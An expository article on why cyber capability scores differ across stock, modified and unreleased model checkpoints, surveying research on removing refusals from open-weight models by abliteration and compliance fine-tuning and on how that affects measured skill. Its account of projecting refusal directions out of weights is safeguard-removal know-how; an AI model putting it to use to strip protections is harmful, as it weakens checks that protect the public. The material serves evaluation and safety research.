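# Reproducibility of capability evaluations on modified or non-public model checkpoints

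## What a checkpoint is and why the choice of one changes a score

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do. The tester gives the model a fixed list of tasks and reports the share it completes as a score. Developers and governments rely on these scores when they decide how freely a model may be distributed, especially in offensive cyber work, where the tasks are to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. The tester runs the tasks on a checkpoint, which is one saved set of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to an input. Several checkpoints can carry the same product name, because training produces a series of them, developers keep revising a model after they have named it, and outsiders make altered copies of some models. Some of the most consequential scores come from checkpoints that outsiders cannot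 obtain. Reproducibility is whether anyone else could repeat those tests and get the same scores.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published two sets of results under the name Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Both sets cover "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours, and "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial control systems. In April, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and could not complete "Cooling Tower". In May, after AISI had received a newer checkpoint, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for "The Last Ones" and 3 of 10 for "Cooling Tower".

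With only ten attempts each, two equally able checkpoints would still differ by chance at least as much as 3 and 6 successes in about 37% of comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). Better evidence that the weights made the difference comes from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI found that an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to partner companies in April was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. According to Epoch AI, some of the people arguing about whether Mythos was a real advance were talking about different checkpoints.

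### The versions a tester may choose

The number of versions an outsider can test depends first on who holds the weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run them on their own machines and alter them. The weights of a closed model stay with its developer, and everyone else sends requests through an interface the developer controls. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It noted that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, however well the model resists manipulative prompts.

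Most models are trained in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues text but has had little training in following or refusing instructions. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent. Refusals usually come from this second stage, and much of the model's skill can too. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) quotes a statement from Z.ai that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training. A test of that shared base model would therefore have shown no difference between the two products.

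The stock checkpoint is the set of weights as the developer released it. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests that Irregular, a security company, ran on the official release of GLM-5.3. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 as well, but its researchers also made an altered copy. Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026) identifies their technique as abliteration, which projects a direction associated with refusal out of the weights. The result is a modified checkpoint, which has the same product name as the stock checkpoint but different weights.

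Developers of closed models have another option, the helpful-only model, which they train to comply with all requests and use internally for testing. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, point out that a developer may not already have such a model as a checkpoint from just before safety training. A developer may train for usefulness and refusal in the same run, in which case no earlier checkpoint has all the skills and none of the refusals, and the developer has to train a helpful-only model separately. Its skill may not exactly match that of the released model. The name given to a version is also not a reliable guide to how compliant it is. Bowen and colleagues note that Meta described some models in a cyber study as running "without guardrails" although those models continued to refuse requests.

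A tester can also leave the weights unchanged and switch off the safeguards around them. Many closed models have system-level filters, classifiers and monitoring that can block a request or a reply regardless of what the weights would have produced. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well language models can simulate a software environment, a task that has little to do with hacking, yet four Claude models returned 3,696 refusals on it. The stated reason for 3,674 of these was a restriction on cyber content, which Anthropic enforces through separate safety classifiers. With the classifiers off, the same checkpoints would presumably have answered many of those items and scored higher.

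Such safeguards can also vary by user, so it is easy to leave them out of the record. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) kept separate results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models from before and after their account passed the first tier of OpenAI's trusted verification. They had to note the account's status by hand because the evaluation log headers do not contain it.

The score of a fixed checkpoint with fixed safeguards still depends on elicitation, which is everything a tester does to draw out a model's best performance: the prompts, the tools, the scaffold (agent software that lets the model act over many steps), the budget of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and sometimes further training. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that performance varies substantially with such choices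 and with the user's expertise. The budget alone can make a large difference. When Kassianik and colleagues let the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash spend up to $2.10 on each hacking challenge, it solved 86.4% of them. Applying a $0.80 cap to the same runs lowered the figure to 76.1%.

Testers sometimes limit elicitation deliberately. For its trend measurements, AISI caps each task at 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold so that models from different years stay comparable. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. On its network simulations, it allows 100 million tokens and thinks performance would probably still improve with more. Two testers with identical weights can therefore publish quite different scores without either having made a mistake.

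### What a refusal does to a score

A model may fail a task because it lacks the skill or because it refuses to try. The difference matters when estimating what an attacker could do with the model, since the attacker may find a way past the refusal. This is the main reason testers look for a version that does not refuse.

Kassianik and colleagues encountered the extreme case on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system or solve a similar puzzle to recover a hidden string. They ran each challenge three times and counted refusals as failures. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because it refused all 117 runs before making a tool call. The researchers attribute the result to a policy filter and reject it as evidence of zero capability. The same model earned 88.4% of the points on a defensive test, an investigation of security logs.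 That test is public and old, so models may have seen some answers in training, and defensive skill is different from offensive skill. Still, a model that did so well on it could probably solve at least some Cybench challenges.

When refusals count as failures, the score splits into two parts:

measured score = attempt rate × success rate on attempted tasks

The attempt rate is the share of tasks the model attempts rather than refuses. The equation holds for any model because the number of attempted tasks cancels, leaving tasks solved divided by all tasks.

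On a set of 1,000 tasks, a stock checkpoint might attempt 600 (60%) and solve half of those, scoring 30%. A modified checkpoint might attempt 980 (98%) and solve 441 of those (45%), scoring 44.1%. The modified checkpoint's score is 14.1 points higher even though its success rate on attempted tasks is 5 points lower. If it had also solved half of the tasks it attempted, it would have scored 49%, so the additional attempts added 19 points and the lower success rate subtracted 4.9.

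The fall from 50% to 45% does not establish that the alteration that removed the refusals also removed some skill, because the two checkpoints attempted different tasks. Suppose the modified checkpoint attempts the same 600 tasks as the original plus 380 new ones, and solves 441 in total, or 45%. If it solves 300 of the old tasks and 141 of the new (37%), it has lost no measurable skill and the new tasks are just harder. If it solves 270 of the old and 171 of the new (45% of each), it has become worse at tasks the original could do.

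Task-by-task results distinguish the two explanations, so a comparison of skill should use only the tasks that both versions attempted. This comparison is limited because the shared tasks are those the stock checkpoint did not refuse, which are probably the milder ones. A modified checkpoint could perform as well on them while being much weaker on the tasks that used to trigger refusals.

The worry about differing sets of tasks applies in practice because refusal rates vary by task. *GlobeBench* found refusals more common on some kinds of items than on others. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 62% of the time in environments made to look like live production systems, compared with 13% on the study's hard challenges. An attempt rate depends on both the model and the task set, so a rate measured on one benchmark cannot be assumed to hold on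 another.

The Cybench results for the three GPT-5.6 models show how much the two parts of a score can differ. The numbers of runs solved and the rates below are derived from the figures that Kassianik and colleagues published.

| Model | Runs not refused, of 117 | Attempt rate | Solved, of runs not refused | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 107 | 91.5% | 93 (86.9%) | 79.5% |
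| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78 | 66.7% | 77 (98.7%) | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11 | 9.4% | 11 (100%) | 9.4% |

Luna has the highest measured score and Sol the lowest, but the order reverses when the models are ranked by success on the runs not refused. Neither ranking is a reliable ranking of skill. Sol's perfect record rests on 11 runs, which may well have been the easy ones. The counting rule also inflates all three models' success rates on the runs not refused. A run counted as a refusal only if it failed, so when a model worked on a challenge for a while and then hit a filter, that failure was removed from its attempts. Measuring Sol's skill at Cybench would require running a version of Sol that attempts the other 106 runs.

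Other testers handle refusals differently. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses), reran refused tasks and did not count the refusals as capability failures. There were only 6 refusals in 648 runs of the stages that produce exploits, so this choice barely affected the results. With Sol's refusal rate, it would determine almost the whole score. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* reports refusal and task success separately, which seems better because readers can see both.

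If a stock checkpoint already attempts every task, removing refusals can't increase the number of tasks it attempts. In Irregular's test, according to Help Net Security, the official release of GLM-5.3 refused none of 13 attack scenarios and completed three of them at least once. A modified checkpoint could have scored higher on the 13 scenarios only through greater skill or luck.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) calculates a model's "effective dangerous capability" by multiplying its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects by the rate at which it complies with openly harmful requests. This product looks like the identity, but it is an estimate. The two rates come from different sets of questions. The multiple-choice questions are harmless enough that models rarely refuse them, and the researchers record the most probable answer letter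 even when a model's most likely reply is a refusal. This separates skill from willingness, but it assumes that a model that picks the right letter would also give a correct and useful answer to the harmful request. Dombrowski and colleagues call their measure a proxy for that reason.

### Three ways to check a published score

The most direct way to check a score is to re-run the test with the same checkpoint, tasks and settings. This catches mistakes in running or reporting the test and shows how much the score varies by chance, since a model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. It doesn't detect flaws in the tasks themselves. Anyone with enough hardware can re-run a test of an unmodified open-weight checkpoint if the tester has published the tasks and settings. For a modified or unreleased checkpoint, whoever holds the weights has to cooperate.

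In a rebuild, the checker recreates the modified checkpoint from the tester's description, without using the original weights, and tests that copy. If the scores agree, the description was good enough and the result did not depend on a peculiarity of one copy. If they disagree, the description may have left out something important or the first result may have been a fluke, and it is difficult to tell which without the original checkpoint.

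An independent test checks the same claim with a different checkpoint, task set or method. Irregular's work and Anthropic's are independent in this sense. Both support the broad claim that GLM-5.3 has serious offensive skill, but neither can confirm a specific percentage the other published. AISI's second round on Mythos Preview was also an independent test, because it ran the same simulations on a different checkpoint. Its result of 6 successes in 10 does not invalidate the earlier 3 in 10, which still applies to the earlier weights.

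## How refusal behaviour is removed from open weights

As a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer takes the list as input and adds to its numbers, and after the last layer the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token. One can picture the list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts, such as the sentiment of a sentence or the truth of a statement, correspond to directions in this space. The more strongly a concept is present, the further the arrow reaches in its direction.

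Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations. They studied 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. To find the direction in each model, they subtracted its average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones. Erasing this direction from the activations made the models answer many harmful requests they had previously refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests as well. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

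The researchers then made the change permanent by altering the weights so that no part of the model could write along the refusal direction. This is mathematically equivalent to erasing the direction every time the model runs. The permanent version became known as abliteration, and it needs no further training and no examples of harmful answers.

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and thought there were probably better ways to find the direction. They also warned that the finding might not hold for larger or later models, and that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself.

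### From one direction to several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that the direction is not unique. Instead of subtracting averages, they used optimisation to adjust a candidate direction until removing it stopped refusals and adding it caused them. In every model they tested, they found regions of up to five dimensions in which any direction had this effect. Some directions were also independent, so removing one did not change how strongly the other appeared in the activations. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more independent directions together stopped more refusals than removing the single direction obtained from averages.

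Models also refuse for reasons other than safety, for example because a question is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of prompts covering these different reasons. The cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so the directions overlapped but were clearly different. Yet adding any one of them raised refusals in much the same way, and the main difference was how the model worded its refusal.

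Researchers still disagree about whether a tester needs to remove several directions. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) cites Joad and colleagues, among others, to argue that removing one direction can be enough even when refusal occupies several dimensions. But the directions that Joad and colleagues tested had near-identical effects only when added to the model, and were much less interchangeable when removed. On Gemma 2 9B, no direction computed from a single set of prompts eliminated more than 14.1% of refusals on a common test, while a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets eliminated 81.1%. Removing one direction can therefore eliminate most refusals, but the result depends heavily on the prompts used to compute it. Joad and colleagues' three models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the numbers may be quite different for the much larger models in recent cyber evaluations.

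Recognising harm and refusing are partly separate in a model. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes work by Zhao and colleagues that found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. A model that has stopped refusing may still represent a request as harmful. The location of refusal within the model also varies. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026) tested 24 open models and found refusal spread widely across layers. The same kind of edit removed most refusals from some models and almost none from others.

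Refusal is harder to remove cleanly from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. In an ordinary chat model, refusal is determined before the first word of the reply, whereas in a reasoning model it can be determined anywhere along the chain. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) computed one refusal direction from the prompt and another from the chain of thought in four open models, and found that the cosine similarity between the two was generally low. They removed each direction separately and scored the replies to 24 requests that all four models normally refuse, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 0.89 with one direction removed and 0.29 with the other removed. Removal also reduced performance more than in the earlier chat models, typically lowering scores on harmless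 reasoning benchmarks by 5 to 30%.

### What projection does to other features

The side effects have a geometric explanation. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and let x be the model's activations. The operation that erases r is a projection:

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The product r · x measures how far x reaches along r. Subtracting that part leaves only what lies at right angles to r. If some other feature f, such as one the model uses for programming, is at right angles to r, the projection does not change it. If the angle between them is θ, the feature loses part of its length:

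|f′|² = |f|² (1 − cos² θ)

Suppose r = (1, 0) in two dimensions. A feature of length 1 whose cosine with r is 0.3 is then roughly (0.3, 0.95). The projection sets the first number to zero, leaving (0, 0.95), so the feature loses 9% of its squared length. A feature of length 1 with cosine 0.6 is (0.6, 0.8). It becomes (0, 0.8) and loses 36%, so doubling the cosine quadruples the loss.

The projection can also erase the difference between two features. A second feature at (−0.6, 0.8) is easy to distinguish from the one at (0.6, 0.8) before the projection, but afterwards both are at (0, 0.8). If the model used that difference to tell a vulnerable program from a patched one, for example, it no longer could. In a real model, the two features would probably differ in other dimensions too, so the model would lose only part of the distinction.

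Features that overlap with the refusal direction only by chance lose almost nothing when it is removed. The activations of Qwen2.5 14B have 5,120 dimensions, and two random directions in that space have an average squared cosine of 1/5,120, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.02%. Abliteration would seriously damage only features that overlap systematically with refusal. Features related to hacking are plausible candidates because they are present in many of the requests that models learn to refuse. If they do overlap, abliteration could do the most damage to the skill that a cyber evaluation is meant to measure, while leaving arithmetic or general knowledge almost intact. This is a conjecture from the geometry, and only tests on hacking tasks could settle it.

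A feature's loss of length does not directly predict a lower score. Even a 36% loss of squared length may not lower the score if later layers can still use the weakened feature. The damage can also be worse than the two-dimensional example suggests, because the example leaves out what later layers compute from the altered activations. Wollschläger and colleagues took two refusal directions at exactly right angles and found that removing either one still weakened the other in later layers.

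### Fine-tuning as the alternative

The other common way to remove refusals is fine-tuning towards compliance, which means further training the model on examples of doing what the user asks. The model can learn from the answers in these examples as well as learning to comply. A fine-tuned checkpoint may therefore score higher because it attempts more tasks, has learned something new, or has had practice with the format. Abliteration doesn't train the model on example answers, so a higher score afterwards is easier to attribute to skill the stock checkpoint already had.

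*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that an abliterated copy of Llama 3.3 70B improved when the researchers trained it further on harmless data. To test whether the training had merely repaired damage from the abliteration, they compared the stock model, the abliterated copy and a fine-tuned copy on 20 harmless chemistry tasks. The fine-tuned copy improved by far more than it needed to match the stock model, so repair could not explain most of the gain. A tester who compared only the stock and fine-tuned versions could have mistaken this improvement for skill that refusals had been hiding.

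Fine-tuning can also bias a measurement downwards. In the Safety Gap experiments, Dombrowski and colleagues used a judge model to rate answers to harmless trivia questions. Fine-tuned Llama 3 models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points lower than the originals. Abliterated versions of the same models showed little change.

Abliteration seems preferable for estimating what the stock weights could already do. A tester who wants to know what an attacker could achieve has good reason to include fine-tuning, since an attacker with the weights can fine-tune them too. Any skill the model gains from fine-tuning is then part of the estimate, and the tester should report it separately from the effect of removing refusals.

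### Checking a modified checkpoint

After altering a model, a tester needs to know whether the refusals are gone and what else has changed. The most direct check for remaining refusals is the refusal rate, the share of a set of harmful requests that the modified checkpoint still refuses. It shows how far a low score on the capability evaluation could still be due to refusals.

A low refusal rate does not guarantee useful answers. Many researchers count refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which counts nonsense as compliance. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed one of the two directions from GPT-OSS-20B, 39.9% of its outputs never reached a final answer, compared with 2.4% before the change. Some were endless loops or gibberish. A phrase search could have recorded these as successes, so the team scored unfinished outputs as zero.

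The rate also depends on the request's context. In a test by Arditi and colleagues, an abliterated Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of harmful requests when given the developer's default system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), while the same weights complied with 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the difference was small and in the opposite direction (79.2% with the prompt and 74.8% without it). A rate measured on short chat questions may also poorly predict how often the model will refuse during a long simulated attack.

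A second check measures how much the alteration changed the model's behaviour on harmless text. At each position in the text, the stock checkpoint assigns a probability P(t) to every possible next token t, and the modified checkpoint assigns a probability Q(t). The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

where the sum runs over all tokens. The tester averages this over many positions. It is zero if the two checkpoints always give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the stock checkpoint gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while the modified one gives 0.8 and 0.2. With natural logarithms, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. Swapping P and Q gives 0.044, so a published figure is hard to compare with another unless the tester also reports the order, the text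 and the number of tokens.

This check is sensitive to small changes, but it doesn't distinguish a harmless change of style from a loss of skill. Averaging can also hide a large change in a few important places. Most importantly, low divergence on recipes and travel questions is weak evidence about the model's ability to write exploit code. Researchers also often use the same measure to choose the alteration. Dombrowski and colleagues, for example, follow a procedure that accepts only directions whose removal leaves the model's outputs on harmless prompts largely unchanged. Low divergence on similar text afterwards is therefore partly a result of that selection.

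The third check is to run benign benchmarks on both checkpoints and compare the scores. In this comparison, Arditi and colleagues found little change on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but consistent drops on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common falsehoods. TruthfulQA covers conspiracy theories and stereotypes, which are close to the subjects models refuse, so the drops may reflect a change in how the model responds more than a loss of knowledge.

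Benign benchmarks miss damage confined to skills they do not test. The type of question also matters. Scores on Dombrowski and colleagues' multiple-choice tests barely changed after the fine-tuning that made open-ended answers much worse. Long agent tasks differ even more from multiple choice, because a small rise in the error rate at each step can add up over hundreds of steps. For the tasks that matter most, there may be no "before" score because the stock checkpoint refused them. A tester can partly fill that gap with harmless tasks that need similar skills, such as finding bugs in a practice program, provided the stock checkpoint attempts them.

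### Many checkpoints under one description

Two checkpoints described as "refusals removed" can differ in which directions the tester removed, how many, where in the model and how strongly, and in whether fine-tuning followed. Both may pass the same check for remaining refusals and still differ in capability. On Gemma 2 2B, removing the direction obtained from averages lowered the TruthfulQA score by 8.0 points, while removing the optimised direction of Wollschläger and colleagues lowered it by 4.4. Their optimisation starts from a random direction, so two runs of the same code could produce different checkpoints.

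An abliterated checkpoint is hard to rebuild exactly. Someone who abliterates GLM-5.3, as Anthropic's researchers did, may get a checkpoint that refuses more often than theirs or is worse at hacking. Its score could then differ from Anthropic's even if Anthropic made no mistake.

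## Measured capability before and after refusal removal

Several teams have tested models before and after removing refusals to see whether the change reduces capability. The results range from no measurable loss to a loss of more than a quarter of a model's score. Most of these tests used multiple-choice questions or tasks that a model completes in a single reply, but the most consequential claims about hacking concern long, multi-step tasks.

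### Knowledge questions

Dombrowski and colleagues tested five Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. They measured knowledge with WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing refusals made little difference at any size. Results were similar for the other subjects and the Qwen models. Compliance, however, rose sharply after refusals were removed. Most stock Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of 283 openly harmful biology requests, while modified versions complied with up to 95%.

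The researchers multiplied accuracy by compliance and found that the gap between stock and modified versions grew with model size. The gap grew because larger models know more, not because removing refusals uncovered more hidden skill in them. At 95% compliance, the product is 0.52 for a model with 55% accuracy and 0.81 for one with 85%, while a stock model that complies with fewer than 5% of requests stays below 0.05 at either accuracy. A tester could already see the larger models' greater knowledge in the stock checkpoints' answers to the multiple-choice questions.

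The 405-billion-parameter model was too large for the toolkit to alter on the team's eight GPUs. The team fine-tuned a compressed copy separately but could not abliterate it, so the abliteration results only cover models up to 72 billion parameters.

The toolkit's code is public, which should make this one of the easier studies to repeat, but two descriptions of the study differ. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), a summary on the website of their research organisation FAR.AI, lists Llama 3.1 70B among the models. The paper lists Llama 3.3 70B instead, and notes that the unmodified version complies far more often than the rest of the family. The summary also describes the harmful requests as reworded WMDP questions, but according to the paper, a language model generated them from a list of topics. Someone who followed the summary could therefore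 get a different score before refusal removal.

Hadetskyi and colleagues abliterated 24 open models with up to about a trillion parameters. They measured capability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects, using 25 questions per subject. The largest drop was 2.8 percentage points, in the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, when they edited 30% of its layers. No other model's score changed by more than 0.6 points, a difference of fewer than ten answers out of about 1,400.

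Some of these stable scores are weak evidence because the edit hardly changed how often the model refused. Mistral Large refused as often as before, and Qwen3-14B's refusal rate fell by only 1.4 percentage points. Kimi K2, the trillion-parameter model, is a better test. Before the edit, it refused every harmful cyber request in the researchers' own set. Afterwards it refused 7%, and its MMLU score hardly changed. On cybercrime requests from public benchmarks, however, its refusal rate fell only from 88% to 51%.

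The researchers also noticed that a modified model complied less the more a request differed from the prompts they had used to find the refusal direction, so it might still refuse many tasks on an unfamiliar hacking benchmark. They work at Cracken AI, which wants unrestricted models for authorised hacking, but they did not measure success on any hacking task.

### Mathematics and reasoning

Knowledge questions can miss damage that appears only when a model has to reason. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested their four reasoning models, which have 7 to 20 billion parameters, on three harder benchmarks: AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and BIG-Bench Extra Hard Mini (varied reasoning problems). The modified model did worse in ten of the twelve comparisons.

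If abliteration had no effect, scores would fall in at least ten of twelve comparisons about 2% of the time, although comparisons on the same model are not fully independent. The typical loss of 5 to 30% is relative, so a model that scored 60% before abliteration would score between 42% and 57% afterwards.

The contrast between recall and calculation is sharper in a single model. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, altered the 9-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 with a tool that automatically searches for good settings. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 70.9% to 52.1%. This 18.8-point fall is far larger than the benchmark's standard error of about 1.3 points. The score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, fell only from 68.0% to 66.5%, so a tester who checked only knowledge would have thought the alteration nearly harmless. But Young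 produced only one checkpoint this way, and a second search might have done more or less damage.

Reasoning models seem to lose more capability from refusal removal than ordinary chat models of the same size. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) abliterated three instruction-tuned models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and a reasoning counterpart of each. He tested them on seven harmless benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. His figures average to a 0.3% loss of performance for the ordinary models and a 4.0% loss for the reasoning models.

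Abliteration also reduced refusal rates less in the reasoning models, by an average of 29.3% compared with 74.4% in the ordinary models. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that refusal in reasoning models is harder to separate from general ability. Halloran's results fit that explanation, but they come from only three pairs of models, and the refusal rate of one reasoning model fell by just 1.1%.

### Help with hacking

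Halloran also gave the six models CyberSecEval 3, a benchmark of 1,000 requests for help with cyberattacks. A reply counted as a success if it would help with the requested attack, and the model did not have to carry out the attack.

The paper's summary describes the abliterated models as 6.1% more capable of aiding cyberattacks, but that figure compares them with copies that Halloran had fine-tuned to remove refusals, not with the original models. Averaging the published results gives success rates of 81.8% for the originals, 86.6% for the fine-tuned copies and 92.0% for the abliterated models.

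Abliteration raised the average rate of helpful replies by about 10 percentage points over the original models. Two models account for almost nine-tenths of that gain: the ordinary 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, which rose from 67.7% to 98.0%, and the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, which rose from 59.0% to 82.4%. Llama 3.1 8B already gave helpful replies to 98.1% of the requests and could hardly improve. Since a refusal counts as an unhelpful reply, these gains probably reflect fewer refusals more than greater skill.

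In another of Halloran's tests, which was closer to an extended task, each model wrote prompts to get a second model to break its rules, with up to 20 tries at each of 200 goals. Abliteration raised the success rate in all 12 comparisons, in one case from 47.9% to 65.0%, while fine-tuning lowered it in six. The abliterated models may have succeeded more often because they refused less, but any loss of skill was too small to cancel that advantage.

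The fine-tuned copies are a poor guide to fine-tuning in general. Halloran trained them on 5,000 examples, of which 98% were harmless text from books and only 2% were harmful requests with compliant answers. The copies became much worse at following precise instructions, with Llama 3.1 8B falling from 79.9% to 30.9% on a benchmark for that skill. Training on book passages could easily cause such a loss, whether or not it changed how often the models refused. Halloran reports an average loss on harmless benchmarks of 13.4% for fine-tuning, against 2.2% for abliteration. The fine-tuning loss may therefore come mainly from his choice of training data.

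Short security tasks with a marking scheme measure skill better. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on 60 prompts: 30 defensive security tasks, such as classifying a vulnerability or repairing code, 20 general tasks and 10 requests for misuse. They projected out the refusal direction at a selected layer at inference time, a lighter intervention than editing weights throughout the model.

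After the refusal direction was removed, the average security score rose from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the refusal rate fell from 17% to 11%. If refused tasks score zero, the models averaged about 0.55 on the tasks they attempted before the removal and 0.56 afterwards, so nearly the whole gain would come from attempting more tasks. Removing a random direction also lowered the refusal rate to 11% and gave a score of 0.47. With 30 security prompts per model, the difference between 0.47 and 0.50 is too small to attribute to the refusal direction.

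Even the direction of the effect on security scores was unstable. In a pilot on 26 of the 60 prompts, projection lowered the scores of all three Qwen models by 0.08 to 0.12, but on the full set it raised the scores of the two larger models. Unsafe compliance with the 10 misuse requests rose from 10% to 47%, so projection clearly made the models more willing to help with misuse, but there is little sign that it made them better or worse at security work.

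Fine-tuning the same three models on 240 generated security examples raised their average score to 0.87 and eliminated refusals on the security tasks. If the stock models had attempted every task with their usual success, they would have scored about 0.55, so the other 0.32 presumably came from effects of the training other than removing refusals.

OpenAI used much heavier training before it released gpt-oss, its family of open-weight reasoning models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, describes how they first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, then trained it in dangerous skills, using web browsing for biology and capture-the-flag challenges for hacking. The hacking training was agentic, meaning the model could run code and act over many steps.

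The altered model still performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields. It seemed to be at most marginally more capable in biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the weights.

OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss estimates what a well-funded attacker could achieve, rather than the effect of removing refusals. Anyone can download the stock gpt-oss weights, but OpenAI did not publish the altered checkpoint. An outsider checking the scores would have to rebuild it, with enough computing power and expertise to match OpenAI's training. If the rebuilt model scored lower, that might only reflect weaker training. Outside experts, including the evaluation organisation METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, reviewed the method before release, but such a review can only find weaknesses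 in the design, not confirm the scores.

### Why the results disagree

An article in *CTC Sentinel*, the journal of the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, argues that removing refusals from frontier-scale models often degrades them, but several of the experiments above found almost no loss of capability. The kind of task, the removal method and the size of the model could each explain the difference.

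| Work | Models | Kind of task | Change after refusal removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dombrowski and colleagues | Ten, 0.5B–405B | Knowledge questions | Little change |
| Hadetskyi and colleagues | 24, 0.6B–1T | Knowledge questions | Largest fall 2.8 points |
| Halloran | Six, 4B–14B | Mostly multiple choice | Average loss of 2.2% (abliteration) or 13.4% (fine-tuning) |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | Four reasoning models, 7B–20B | Mathematics, science and reasoning | Typically a relative loss of 5–30% |
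| Young | Three, 7B–9B | School mathematics | From +1.5 to −18.8 points |
| Isaac and Gervais | Three, 0.5B–3B | Short security tasks | +0.04 (projection) or +0.41 (fine-tuning), on a scale from 0 to 1 |

Task type explains much of the difference in measured losses. The studies that found almost no loss relied mainly on multiple-choice questions, while the largest losses from abliteration appeared in mathematics and multi-step reasoning. The Yi model gives the clearest evidence because the same altered weights lost 1.6 points on multiple-choice questions and 18.8 on multi-step problems. One likely reason is that a small error early in a calculation can make every later step wrong, while a multiple-choice question needs only one correct choice.

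The effect on capability also depends on the removal method. When Young altered the same Yi model with two simpler tools, which edit the weights in a single pass, its mathematics score rose by 1.5 points with one and fell by 0.4 with the other. On Mistral 7B, all three tools left the mathematics score within a point of the original. No tool harmed every model, and each model had at least one tool that did not harm it. However, Young reports refusal rates only for the tool that searches for settings, and the simpler tools may have done less damage partly because they removed fewer refusals. A fair comparison would adjust each tool until the altered models refused equally often, then compare their capability.

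The same procedure can also leave very different amounts of refusal in different models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* compares older and newer releases in five pairs of open models, using the same prompts and nominal search budget, and counts refusals on 972 harmful requests. After one or more refusal directions were removed, the newer release's refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older one's. With a method that adjusts the weight matrices without looking for a direction, the range was 26 points lower to 34 points higher.

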